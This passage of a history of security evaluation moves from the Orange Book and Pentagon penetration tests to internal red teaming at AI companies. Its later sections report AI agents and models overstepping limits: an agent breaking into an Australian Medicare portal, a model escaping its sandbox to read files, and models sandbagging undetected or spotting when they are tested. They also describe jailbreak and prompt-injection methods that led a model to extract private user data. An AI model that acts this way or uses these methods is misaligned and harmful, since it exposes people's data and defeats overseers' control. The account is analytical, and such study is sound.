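The government had tried to increase demand with a 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluations per year rose to a peak of 17 in 1994, but most of the growth was at C2 and B1. Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 evaluations, counting new versions of the same product separately, and only 15 of them were at B2 or above.

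Lipner blames the shortage of highly rated products mostly on weak demand. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM stopped selling a B2 version of its Xenix operating system and gave it away. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls. These controls did not suit all military work either, since a Naval Research Laboratory experiment found that a message system built on Bell's model was almost unusable.

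Schaefer puts more of the blame on slow, unpredictable evaluation, which he says drove vendors away. The two explanations overlap, because a product that spends years in evaluation is old when it reaches buyers. But Lipner's explains the top classes better. Even the Center's director and most of its office chiefs would not use the products on their own list, and faster evaluation would not have made those products easier to use.

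Government purchasing rules made matters worse. Once Multics had its B2 rating, a purchasing officer refused to let the Air Force ask for a B2 system, on the grounds that a requirement only one company could meet was anticompetitive. Other agencies demanded A1 for systems that needed only B1. At least one asked for A2, a class dropped from the criteria before publication because nobody knew how to meet it.

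### From breaking systems to reading about them

A product first went through a design phase, in which evaluators estimated its likely class mainly from the vendor's documents, with little or no use of the product itself. Hands-on testing came later, and for most products it did not include a full penetration test.

The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) explains why documents mattered so much. Evaluators can see whether a system has a password check, but they cannot easily see how well it was built or test every possible input. They therefore look for indirect signs of quality, such as careful records, controlled changes and trustworthy developers. The paper notes that two identical products could receive different ratings if one came from security-cleared staff with "reams of documentation" and the other did not.

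The documents had some value, since writing down a design can expose mistakes, and the Michigan students had found such papers extremely useful. But Lipner writes that vendors added staff or hired contractors to produce documents for the evaluators, while the developers went on working without using those documents. Such documents might not match the finished product, so an evaluator who checked only whether they were complete would be testing the vendor's ability to write documents.

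The rating also applied to a product that few customers ran. Evaluators needed a version that would not change, so by the time they finished, the version on sale was several updates ahead. The Center later created a procedure for extending C2 and B1 ratings to new versions. In 1991 the National Research Council's committee found that no rated computer included its network software. A customer who connected one to a network formally voided the rating and added unexamined code that mattered for security.

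The committee wanted people outside the company to review a product's design early, while changes were still cheap. After that, it would rely more on experience with the product in use and organised reporting of security failures. This would protect early customers less, as the committee admitted, but it would test the product people were using.

### Lipner's verdict

Lipner concludes that the negatives of the Orange Book appear to outweigh the positives. The book made vendors more aware of security, and features required for C2 are now common, though he doubts anyone can show that vendors would not have added them anyway. He weighs these benefits against years of effort spent on mandatory controls that customers did not want, excessive documentation, and discretionary features that nobody used. The government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

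In the 1970s he was at MITRE, helping the Air Force with its security research, and Schaefer lists him as a member of the Air Force tiger team. By 1985 he was at Digital Equipment, and the Orange Book's acknowledgements list him as a reviewer. He later ran a secure development programme at Microsoft. His verdict is more persuasive because he was criticising ideas he had helped to promote, but he had also spent decades working for companies that had to satisfy evaluators.

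Schaefer still thought the Orange Book was an important step and better than the criteria that replaced it. He regretted its wording and how the Center applied it, but not its short hierarchy of classes. Lipner's objection is more basic, because clearer wording would not have created customers for B2 systems.

### Laboratories that vendors choose and pay

The Center evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries developed their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain agreed on a shared set, and companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic faced two evaluations. The Common Criteria replaced both systems. Lipner dates the signing to 1999. By the time he wrote his history, 17 countries carried out evaluations under the Common Criteria and another nine accepted the results.

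Under the Common Criteria, a vendor chooses a licensed commercial laboratory and pays it to evaluate the product. The vendor also has a large say in the scope, because it writes a document listing the product's security functions and the threats they should resist, or adopts a ready-made list for that type of product. The laboratory examines the product against this document and reports to a national certification body, which decides whether to issue a certificate. Some proposals for AI evaluators involve a similar choice between government staff and paid laboratories.

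Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, criticized this arrangement in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that a vendor will look for the laboratory that makes evaluation easiest, by asking fewer questions, charging less or finishing sooner. Customers rely on the certificate but do not choose the laboratory.

Suppose that one laboratory usually takes six months to evaluate a product and another takes nine because it searches more thoroughly for flaws. Both evaluations lead to the same certificate, and customers cannot tell which laboratory did the better job. A vendor that chooses the stricter laboratory pays for three more months of work and loses sales while it waits. If vendors choose the quicker one instead, the stricter one loses business until it relaxes its standards, even if nobody takes a bribe or writes a false report.

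Defenders of the system answer that governments supervise the laboratories. In the United States, the government's standards agency accredits them and checks their staff and methods, and a laboratory that does poor work can lose its accreditation and therefore its business. The certification body reviews each evaluation, so the laboratory paid by the vendor does not make the final decision. Private laboratories can also hire more people when demand rises, whereas the Center had to ration its staff.

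These safeguards work only if the supervisors can recognise a weak evaluation and are willing to punish it. A certification body that reads a laboratory's report will not see a flaw that nobody looked for. Anderson thought the threat of losing a licence had failed to offset the commercial pressure. He based this partly on disputes in which he had been involved, which are not a fair sample of evaluations because people rarely argue about products that work. His account of the incentives is convincing, but it does not show how often laboratories gave in to them.

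Commercial laboratories had reason to be too lenient, but the Center had the opposite incentive. It earned nothing from vendors and lost little when an evaluation dragged on, while the vendor paid for every extra demand. Its government evaluators therefore had little reason to avoid being too strict or too slow.

### Evaluated products under attack

Evaluations changed little at first when vendors began paying laboratories to do them. Lipner writes that early Common Criteria evaluations resembled those under the Orange Book, with the same extensive design documents and frequent interpretations by the evaluation agencies.

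In the late 1990s, a growing number of independent researchers looked for flaws in commercial software and published them. They could do this without the vendor's permission, and neither the vendor nor an evaluation agency chose what they examined. According to Lipner, their work showed that evaluated products "fared no better under attack" than others.

Lipner gives no counts of flaws in evaluated and unevaluated products, and a fair comparison would be difficult because popular systems attract more attackers and are also more likely to be certified. Even if the comparison is right, it does not prove that vendor payments were to blame. Schaefer complained that Microsoft's Windows NT, which had a C2 rating, needed regular security patches, but C2 was never meant to indicate much resistance to attack, whoever did the evaluation.

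The countries using the Common Criteria began to question its effectiveness as early as 2005. They eventually concluded that the detailed examinations that required so much design documentation brought no benefit. They turned to narrow descriptions of particular security features, with fixed tests to check that each feature works.

In March 2014 the US body that oversees these evaluations announced that broad evaluation of general-purpose operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. It would limit itself to tightly specified tests of particular features. Such tests are cheaper and more consistent, and they leave less room for laboratories to be lenient or for evaluators to invent requirements. But they check a product against a specification instead of searching for flaws. GCOS, whose password list was exposed, could still have passed a test of whether it accepted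 correct passwords and rejected wrong ones.

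## Pentagon network tests from 1992 and whether flaws were fixed

A military base's security depended partly on its passwords and settings and on whether anyone was watching for intruders, so a commander couldn't judge it from product ratings alone. In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) began testing this by attacking the Defense Department's own computers over the Internet. Auditors later published counts of how often such tests succeeded and what happened to the flaws. Schell had published no such counts for the tests of the 1970s.

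### Attacks that nobody noticed

DISA's first results appear in GAO's *Information Security* (1996), a report to Congress by the General Accounting Office.

| Stage | Attacks | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 38,000 | | 100% |
| Successful | about 24,700 | 65% | 65% |
| Detected by the target | 988 | 4% | 2.6% |
| Reported to DISA | 267 | 27% | 0.7% |

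The targets therefore noticed one in 25 successful attacks and reported one in 93. GAO gives the second figure as one in 150. Dividing by all attempts gives one in 142, so GAO probably used that total instead of the number of successful attacks.

GAO also repeated a DISA estimate that the department might have suffered 250,000 real attacks in 1995. Installations reported 559 that year. If they reported one attack in 142, as they did in the tests, the true number would be about 80,000. GAO does not explain why DISA's estimate is higher.

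The 65 percent success rate may not hold for the whole department either. DISA tested installations that asked to be tested, and by March 1996 the testing programmes had reached less than 1 percent of the department's systems. Those installations may have cared more about security than the rest, or may already have suspected a problem.

DISA's testers used techniques that anyone could find on the Internet, against weaknesses that DISA had already publicised in alerts to the military services. Many of the break-ins must therefore have succeeded because nobody had acted on an alert. No department-wide policy required anyone to correct a known flaw, and many of the people responsible for security had other jobs. In an Air Force survey, 377 of 706 system administrators described security as a secondary duty, and 325 of 709 did not know the procedures for reporting flaws and incidents.

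### What an unannounced test measures

Testers can find a flaw whether or not the staff expect them. But staff who know about a test will be looking for intruders, so the testers cannot learn whether anyone would have noticed them on an ordinary day. An unannounced test can measure how long an intruder stays hidden, whether the person who notices tells anyone, and whether the response works.

DISA's tests were not entirely unannounced, because somebody at each installation had requested them. GAO does not say whether the administrators on duty knew. If they did, they probably missed real attacks even more often than they missed the tests.

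The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, runs some tests in two stages. According to CISA, its team first imitates a foreign government's hackers without warning and measures how long such hackers could remain on the network. The team then works openly with the defenders on what it found. CISA began one such test of a federal agency in early 2023. SecurityWeek reported that the agency still had not noticed five months later, and that CISA had to tell the agency's security staff.

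Secrecy has risks, as the crashes during the Multics test showed. CISA therefore keeps a few insiders, whom it calls trusted agents, informed. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test in which the team found a web shell (a small program for controlling a server remotely) left over from an earlier programme for reporting flaws. The team used it to get in and immediately told the trusted agents.

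### Eligible Receiver, June 1997

Eligible Receiver 97, the best-known unannounced test of the Pentagon's networks, ran from 9 to 13 June 1997. It was part of a series of exercises directed by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The Joint Chiefs' declassified briefing *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97* calls it the first large-scale exercise in responding to an attack on the nation's information systems. Most participants had no advance notice, according to E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*.

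*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) describes how an NSA red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The team only simulated its attacks on electric power and emergency telephone lines, basing them on weaknesses it believed were real. It really did attack Defense Department computers, but used only commonly available hacking tools. This made the results harder to dismiss, because nobody could attribute them to the NSA's secret techniques.

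The priority targets included the National Military Command Center and the headquarters responsible for the Pacific, space, transport and special operations. The team got into many computers, changed and removed data, and disrupted e-mail and telephone service. Keith Abernethy, who directed its targeting, said the defenders were "on the run" by the third day and the team had used only about 30 percent of what it could have used.

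That percentage is the attackers' own estimate, and other figures are no more certain. Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* credits the team with complete control of more than 35 government networks, a number that does not appear in the Joint Chiefs' briefing. E&E News quotes a scholar who called the exercise "a myth that functions even without proof". The briefing has since confirmed that the intrusions were real, but not how many there were or how far they went.

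The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily censored set of slides, describes the first weeks after the exercise. The NSA had given DISA about 80 percent of its list of flaws and expected to finish by 1 August. Specialists were visiting the commands the team had attacked, and the Joint Staff planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises. This was a better plan for checking repairs than IBM or Michigan had published, but the slides do not show how many flaws were fixed.

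In February 1998, real intruders entered military computers through a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The Defense Department could not identify them and considered whether they were preparing an attack connected with planned operations in the Gulf. The FBI traced them to two 16-year-old boys in California. The Joint Chiefs' briefing concluded that the incident confirmed the findings of Eligible Receiver. Eight months after that exercise, the department still lacked an effective warning system and adequate ways to detect intruders.

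In December 1998 the department created a joint task force to defend its networks, and this eventually grew into US Cyber Command. Martelle credits the exercise for the task force, but the task force came 18 months after the exercise and only 10 months after the teenagers' break-in, so it is hard to know what the exercise would have achieved alone. In the 1970s officials had asked Schell for proof in the form of an intruder caught in the act, and the two boys came close to providing it.

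The new task force did not settle whether the flaws were fixed. GAO's 1999 follow-up, *DOD Information Security*, reported that serious weaknesses continued. A 2001 GAO report, also titled *Information Security*, found that the Pentagon still had to establish, among other things, a department-wide process for regularly checking systems for weaknesses.

The testers had little control over publication. After he retired, Captain Michael Sare, who led the red team, had to file a freedom of information request to get documents about his own test released. The final observation report became public only in February 2021, when the National Security Archive announced it in *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* (2021).

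### Findings that did not reach the people who could fix them

In *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported that tested organisations had failed to deal effectively with 15 of 59 flaws that red teams had found. They had therefore corrected or reduced the risk from the other 44, or about 75 percent. Where they failed, some organisations had wrongly assumed that their staff had fixed the flaw. Others lacked money, could not work out a solution or did not know about the finding.

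The testers were partly to blame for that ignorance. An Air Force red team left 14 of its 28 findings out of the written report on one base because its commander did not consider them significant. One omitted finding was that information from a secret network was stored on an unclassified one. After testing a headquarters in Kansas, the Air Force team briefed the chief information officer but wrote no report, so the head of the communications branch did not know that the team had found diagrams of the secret network in an unclassified shared folder.

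Army and Air Force teams had also agreed not to release reports outside the organisations they tested, although the Chairman's instructions required them to send copies to several other defence bodies. The teams wanted to keep outsiders from learning about the weaknesses, but those outsiders included the people responsible for spotting flaws that recurred across the department.

These red teams did not work for the companies that built the systems, but they normally tested by invitation and negotiated the rules with each host. A host that disliked the terms could choose not to request a test, which gave the teams a reason to accept secrecy. SDC's commercial clients had demanded similar secrecy.

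### One repair out of twenty

GAO, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, returned to the subject in 2018 with *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. Its auditors reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 of weapons under development and found that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could endanger their missions. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team displayed a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

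One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the new testers used the old flaws to take control. Officials said they had identified a solution, but that it had not been implemented because of a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited 10 flaws that earlier testers had reported. By contrast, the intelligence organisation that patched GCOS did make its repairs, though testers then got past them.

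Some delays are easier to justify. Officials in one programme were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but fully testing a patch could take months, and a faulty patch in an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. GAO also notes that programmes can still fix flaws before a weapon enters service.

Detection had not obviously improved since the 1990s. One team worked for several weeks unnoticed, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately "noisy". One system's intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers, but it was always red, so the operators ignored it. When a team forced another system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. GAO gives no overall detection rate to compare with DISA's 4 percent.

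The figure of 1 in 20 is also an example, not an average. The 75 percent from 2012 covers more organisations, but still only a few. The DoD Office of Inspector General published a newer and much broader count, reporting that by August 2020 the department had closed 197 of 656 cybersecurity recommendations, or 30 percent. Some of the open ones dated back to 2011. Auditors' recommendations can ask for new policies as well as technical repairs, so this figure doesn't measure the share of flaws that were fixed.

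The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) also examined what had happened since 2012. A government website lists four of its recommendations as open. One is for US Southern Command to rank the unrepaired flaws that red teams had found there and act immediately on the most dangerous.

Another audit might have shown what share of the flaws found in weapons were fixed. In January 2020 the office issued a memorandum titled *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components*, about flaws that testers had found in programmes for buying new systems. The published file's name includes "TERMINATION", so the office probably ended the audit early.

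### Whether the attacks were realistic

Some programme officials told GAO that the weapon tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have, and testers had even asked the programme office to point out problem areas. Test organisations and the NSA replied that enemies do not share the testers' limits on time and money. Giving testers information and access partly makes up for those limits, so a short test can imitate a more capable attacker.

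The tests had substantial limits in time and scope. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. A single attacker working 40 hours a week for six months would have more than 1,000 hours. With so little time, testers looked for the easiest way in and left other flaws undiscovered. One team could not attack the contractor's corporate networks, even though the weapon used them. Other teams had to simulate connections to outside systems. The tests generally left out industrial control systems, such as those that run a ship's engines, and did not cover counterfeit parts.

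The officials had a point, because testers who start with an authorised account do not show that a stranger could get one. But many of the attacks GAO describes did not depend on special help. Testers found default passwords on the Internet, and in some cases scanning a system was enough to shut down parts of it. Enemies can also sometimes get inside access. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2013 that "the adversary is in our networks".

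Some officials who expressed confidence had no test results. They cited a list of the security controls they had installed, but testers routinely got past poorly configured controls.

GAO does not say how many tests began with special access, so readers can't tell how many results the officials' objection affects. One assessment avoided this problem by distinguishing between kinds of attacker. It found that the weapon kept out remote attackers, but not authorised users or people who could physically reach it, such as visitors touring a ship. Officials can then discount attacks that need access they consider unlikely, but they remain responsible for addressing the others.

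## Red teams inside AI companies

The Pentagon's red teams attacked systems that other organisations had built, whereas a frontier AI company's own employees are usually the first to attack its models. These testers would not meet the Ware task force's standard, because they answer to the same management as the people whose work they test. But they see a model long before any outsider does, so the company can fix the flaws they find before the public can exploit them.

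Most public evidence about this work comes from two kinds of document, both written by the companies. A system card, which Google calls a model card, accompanies a new model and describes the company's tests of it and their results. A safety framework sets out which dangers the company will look for in its models and how it will respond to them.

### Who runs the tests and who can stop a release

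Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes the company's procedure in unusual detail. Microsoft first screens its most advanced models for general abilities, such as reasoning and software engineering, using benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). It does this during and after the first long stage of training, after the later stages and before release, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier abilities, testers assess it more deeply by attacking it and trying to draw out everything it can do, for example by connecting it to extra tools. They then rate it low, medium, high or critical for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

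At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision rather than the testers. These executives receive the results and a recommendation, and must also judge whether the assessment was an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce enough. It does not state how long a test should last. It also tracks loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, but it was still working out how to test for this before release.

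OpenAI now tests some models before most of its staff can use them. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its instructions and limits, and a poor result can block internal use. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent, which carries out programming tasks by itself. The company tightened its controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and again when it realised that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems without human guidance. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that a safety committee of its board could delay a public release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

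Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers pre-deployment tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. The May 2025 version of that policy left the release decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Fortune reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous abilities, belonged to the policy division and had a mandate to publicise its findings. Other safety teams reported to technical managers. This arrangement puts some distance between the red team and the engineers who train the models, but also places it close to colleagues whose job is to influence governments.

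According to Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the human red team was outside the group that developed the model, and the developers received only high-level findings. That makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the specific tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for checks on dangerous abilities throughout a model's life. Under the previous version, if a model's abilities had reached a dangerous level, a governance body inside the company had to approve the model before general release.

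| Company | Internal testers | When they test | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff and automated attackers | Before wide internal use and before public release | Company leadership; since 2024 a board committee can delay |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team, in the policy division as of 2025, and other safety teams | Before deployment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, as of 2025 |
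| Google DeepMind | Specialists outside the development team, as of 2025 | Throughout the model's life | Internal governance body, as of 2025 |
| Microsoft | Staff, with outside experts for some tests | During and after training, before release, then at least every six months | Executive officers or their delegates |

All four companies' published policies give the power to hold back a release to executives, directors or a governance body. A tester who finds a serious problem has to persuade people who may also have a launch date to meet. Public examples of an internal red team persuading them to delay a major model are hard to find.

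### How much time testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate its newest models, down from several months. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and one of them said that they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the company's testing. OpenAI replied that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them.

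That reply is partly reasonable. Automated tests can try thousands of known attacks overnight, and a company that has tested many similar models can reuse much of that work. But automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet, and the tester's remark about GPT-4 suggests that people sometimes need weeks with a model to find them.

Google faced a similar complaint that spring. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish information about its models' abilities and risks. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was coming. When a short card appeared, Kevin Bankston, a specialist in AI governance, told Fortune it suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that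 Google might now publish results only once a model was available to all its users. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because only Google knew when its tests had ended.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, gives a more recent timeline in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio got access to OpenAI's latest flagship model on 26 October 2026 and reported preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days in all, but only seven with something close to the released version, and OpenAI had four days to act on the final report.

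This is more time than the Financial Times described in 2025, but much less than the six months for GPT-4. OpenAI's own testers almost certainly had the model for longer than SecureBio did, but a published figure is hard to find. The same is true of the other three companies.

### Microsoft's account of 100 products

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues describe the daily work of their own internal team, Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft set up the team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

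The team plans an operation by starting with a harm that could occur in the real world, such as the theft of private data, and then working out who might cause it and how. That person may be an ordinary user rather than an attacker. In one operation, testers posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses without mentioning gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker has worked to obtain it.

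Knowing the product helps the team choose its tests. A small model may be unable to decode instructions in an unusual encoding, so testing for this wastes time, while a larger model may decode and follow them. The setting matters too, because the same model can do more damage when summarising patients' records than when helping someone write fiction.

Simple attacks often worked as well as mathematical ones that need access to a model's internals. One model usually refused dangerous requests when they were typed but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions across an image. Other attacks combined several weaknesses. In one, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material the model would read, which made it write a script that called those functions. The testers ran the script to extract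 private user data.

Some flaws were outside the AI model. One video-processing product relied on an outdated component, and an attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach internal parts of the service. The product's engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testers who examined only the model would have missed this flaw.

The team also distinguishes its work from benchmarking, because red teamers can look for new harms while benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. To find out whether a persuasive model could run scams, the team connected one to speech software to build an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation.

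Microsoft's testers use an open-source tool called PyRIT to generate attacks and score the answers. Automated scoring works well for obvious cases such as hate speech, but the testers found it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where they needed specialists. Language is another limit. In a test of one family of models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. But all four are widely written, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result may not hold for languages with less training text.

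The last lesson in "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which sounds a lot like penetrate and patch. The paper argues that this practice is worthwhile because it makes attacks more expensive, but says it cannot make a model secure. Schell would have agreed about that limit. His alternative was a core small enough to verify, and the paper describes no equivalent for a language model.

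The paper describes how the red team attacks products, but it doesn't include how many flaws the team found or how many Microsoft fixed. This is a large gap in its evidence of how well internal testing works. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for dealing with them. Microsoft also chose which five operations to present as case studies.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 100 red team operations in 2025 and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. The earlier paper implies about 1.25 products per operation, and at that rate 100 operations would cover about 125 products, or 5 percent of the number reviewed. The two periods overlap only partly and the units may differ, but most products are probably released after other checks, without an attack by the central red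 team.

### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

Insiders can test a model while it is still in training, when it is easiest to change. They can also learn from watching colleagues use it. OpenAI, for example, based the monitoring in Astra's public release on a system it had first used on its own staff's work. When an outside team arrives three weeks before launch, the company has already made most of the important decisions.

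Insiders also know how the company trained the model, which lets them design fairer tests. OpenAI uses automated attackers to produce jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and trains its models to resist them. A model might do well on a test only because it was trained on similar attacks, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used for training. An outsider who did not know which attacks the model was trained on could not have compared its results on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

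Insiders can also remove a product's outer defences and test the model alone, or use records that the company would be reluctant to share. OpenAI tested Astra on simulated versions of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to earlier coding agents. Astra triggered roughly half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Good access was just as valuable to the students who tested the Michigan Terminal System with its builder's help.

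Repairs can be quick because the people who can change the model work in the same company as the red team. When intensive automated red teaming found jailbreaks that worked on many different requests, OpenAI improved GPT-5.6's defences against them. The company also acted quickly when SecureBio reported that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. Before launch, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused all of them. Karger and Schell, by contrast, had needed a staged demonstration for a vice president before Honeywell would improve Multics. But SecureBio is an outsider, and it does not say whether OpenAI's own testers had noticed the problem.

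Companies also publish bad news about their own models. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected when told to evade the monitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes similar admissions about the next version, including weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which OpenAI partly corrected, and more signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. Mowshowitz often criticizes OpenAI and doubts that its safeguards would be enough when it mattered most, but he credited the company for reporting the jailbreak problem plainly.

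### Shared assumptions and control of the write-up

A company's testers look mainly for the dangers that the company has thought of. Google used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement to decide how Gemini 3 Pro might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain. Both Google and Microsoft consult outside experts, which reduces the risk of missing a danger that insiders overlook. But if everyone consulted overlooks a way to cause a disaster, the testers will probably not examine it.

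Automation can quickly reproduce the same blind spot. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, helps both train and test the company's models. One of its tests uses prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. In this test, the share of attacks that succeeded against OpenAI's models fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent with Astra, a factor of about 18.

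That is a big improvement against the attacks OpenAI generated, but another group might generate different ones. Testing with an attacker that played no part in training helps, but people at the same company built both attackers and may share habits, like the two teams from one office in the invented example of counting flaws. A persistent attacker could also still get through. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed would be 1 − 0.9979^1000, or about 88 percent.

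Pressure to release a model can affect testing even if nobody tells a tester to ignore a flaw. Managers can shorten the schedule, or decide that a partial fix is good enough because a competitor is about to launch. Testers who own shares in their employer may lose money if the release is delayed. Such pressure could explain the fall in testing time at OpenAI, but so could greater efficiency, and the published evidence does not show how much each contributed.

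The company also controls how it describes the results. Google (2026) states that it tests its models and products through "scaled evaluations and red teaming". But the safety scores in Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* come from automated evaluations, so readers can't learn from them what the red team found. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed the industry's practices and argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They accepted that red teaming may work well in private, but objected to public claims from which readers learn very little.

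A company that reports its test results frankly still interprets them itself. An outside partner testing Claude Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic disclosed the incident and rated it low severity. The rating may be right, but readers have little information with which to dispute it.

The companies correct some of their mistakes. Anthropic amended its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the card described a grading change that was not yet in place when the company produced the published scores. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised its scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the test incorrectly. Publishing such corrections is good practice, but most readers could not have found these errors themselves because they could not see how the companies had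 run the tests.

### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's incident disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then got into the Medicare portal, where it accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

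Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from government emails and text messages. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
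| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

Some of the delay is understandable, since OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs and may not have known about it for most of the first 54 days. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by then the security team had a record of the breach. The Australian government was slow too. Its staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it only nine days after it arrived.

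OpenAI had sent the email to an address where the public can report security problems. It told Services Australia that a model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. That wording sounds like a helpful tip, but the email also said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information. According to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, the delay angered Australian officials. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident might also have compromised three other government systems.

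OpenAI has acknowledged at least one other incident. It wrote in its system card for Astra that the Hugging Face incident had exposed vulnerabilities and that it had responded with strict controls on training and evaluations. When it later tightened its safeguards further, it paused internal work that did not comply. In November the company included a section on incident response and disclosure in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its account of how it handles risk from training to release.

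These disclosures are good evidence that the incidents happened, since a company has little reason to invent embarrassing stories about its own products. They also show that OpenAI was searching old records for problems. Other developers can learn from the cases, whereas buyers of GCOS in the 1970s had nothing comparable to consult.

But voluntary disclosures cannot show how common such incidents are. Suppose two companies each have 40. One detects 20 and publishes them all, while the other detects five and publishes none. The public might conclude that the more careful company is the more dangerous one. A company that worries about this comparison has a reason to search less thoroughly or publish less.

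Rates are more useful than counts, but they also depend on what the company detects. Anthropic reported that one group of unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 occurred in less than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. That could still mean almost 1,000 cases per 10 million outputs, and the rate excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

A company that discloses voluntarily also chooses when to disclose and whom to tell first. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, according to government messages. The government released almost 100 pages of these messages on 23 November, after a senator asked for them, and much of the detailed timeline comes from them.

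## Outside evaluators of frontier models

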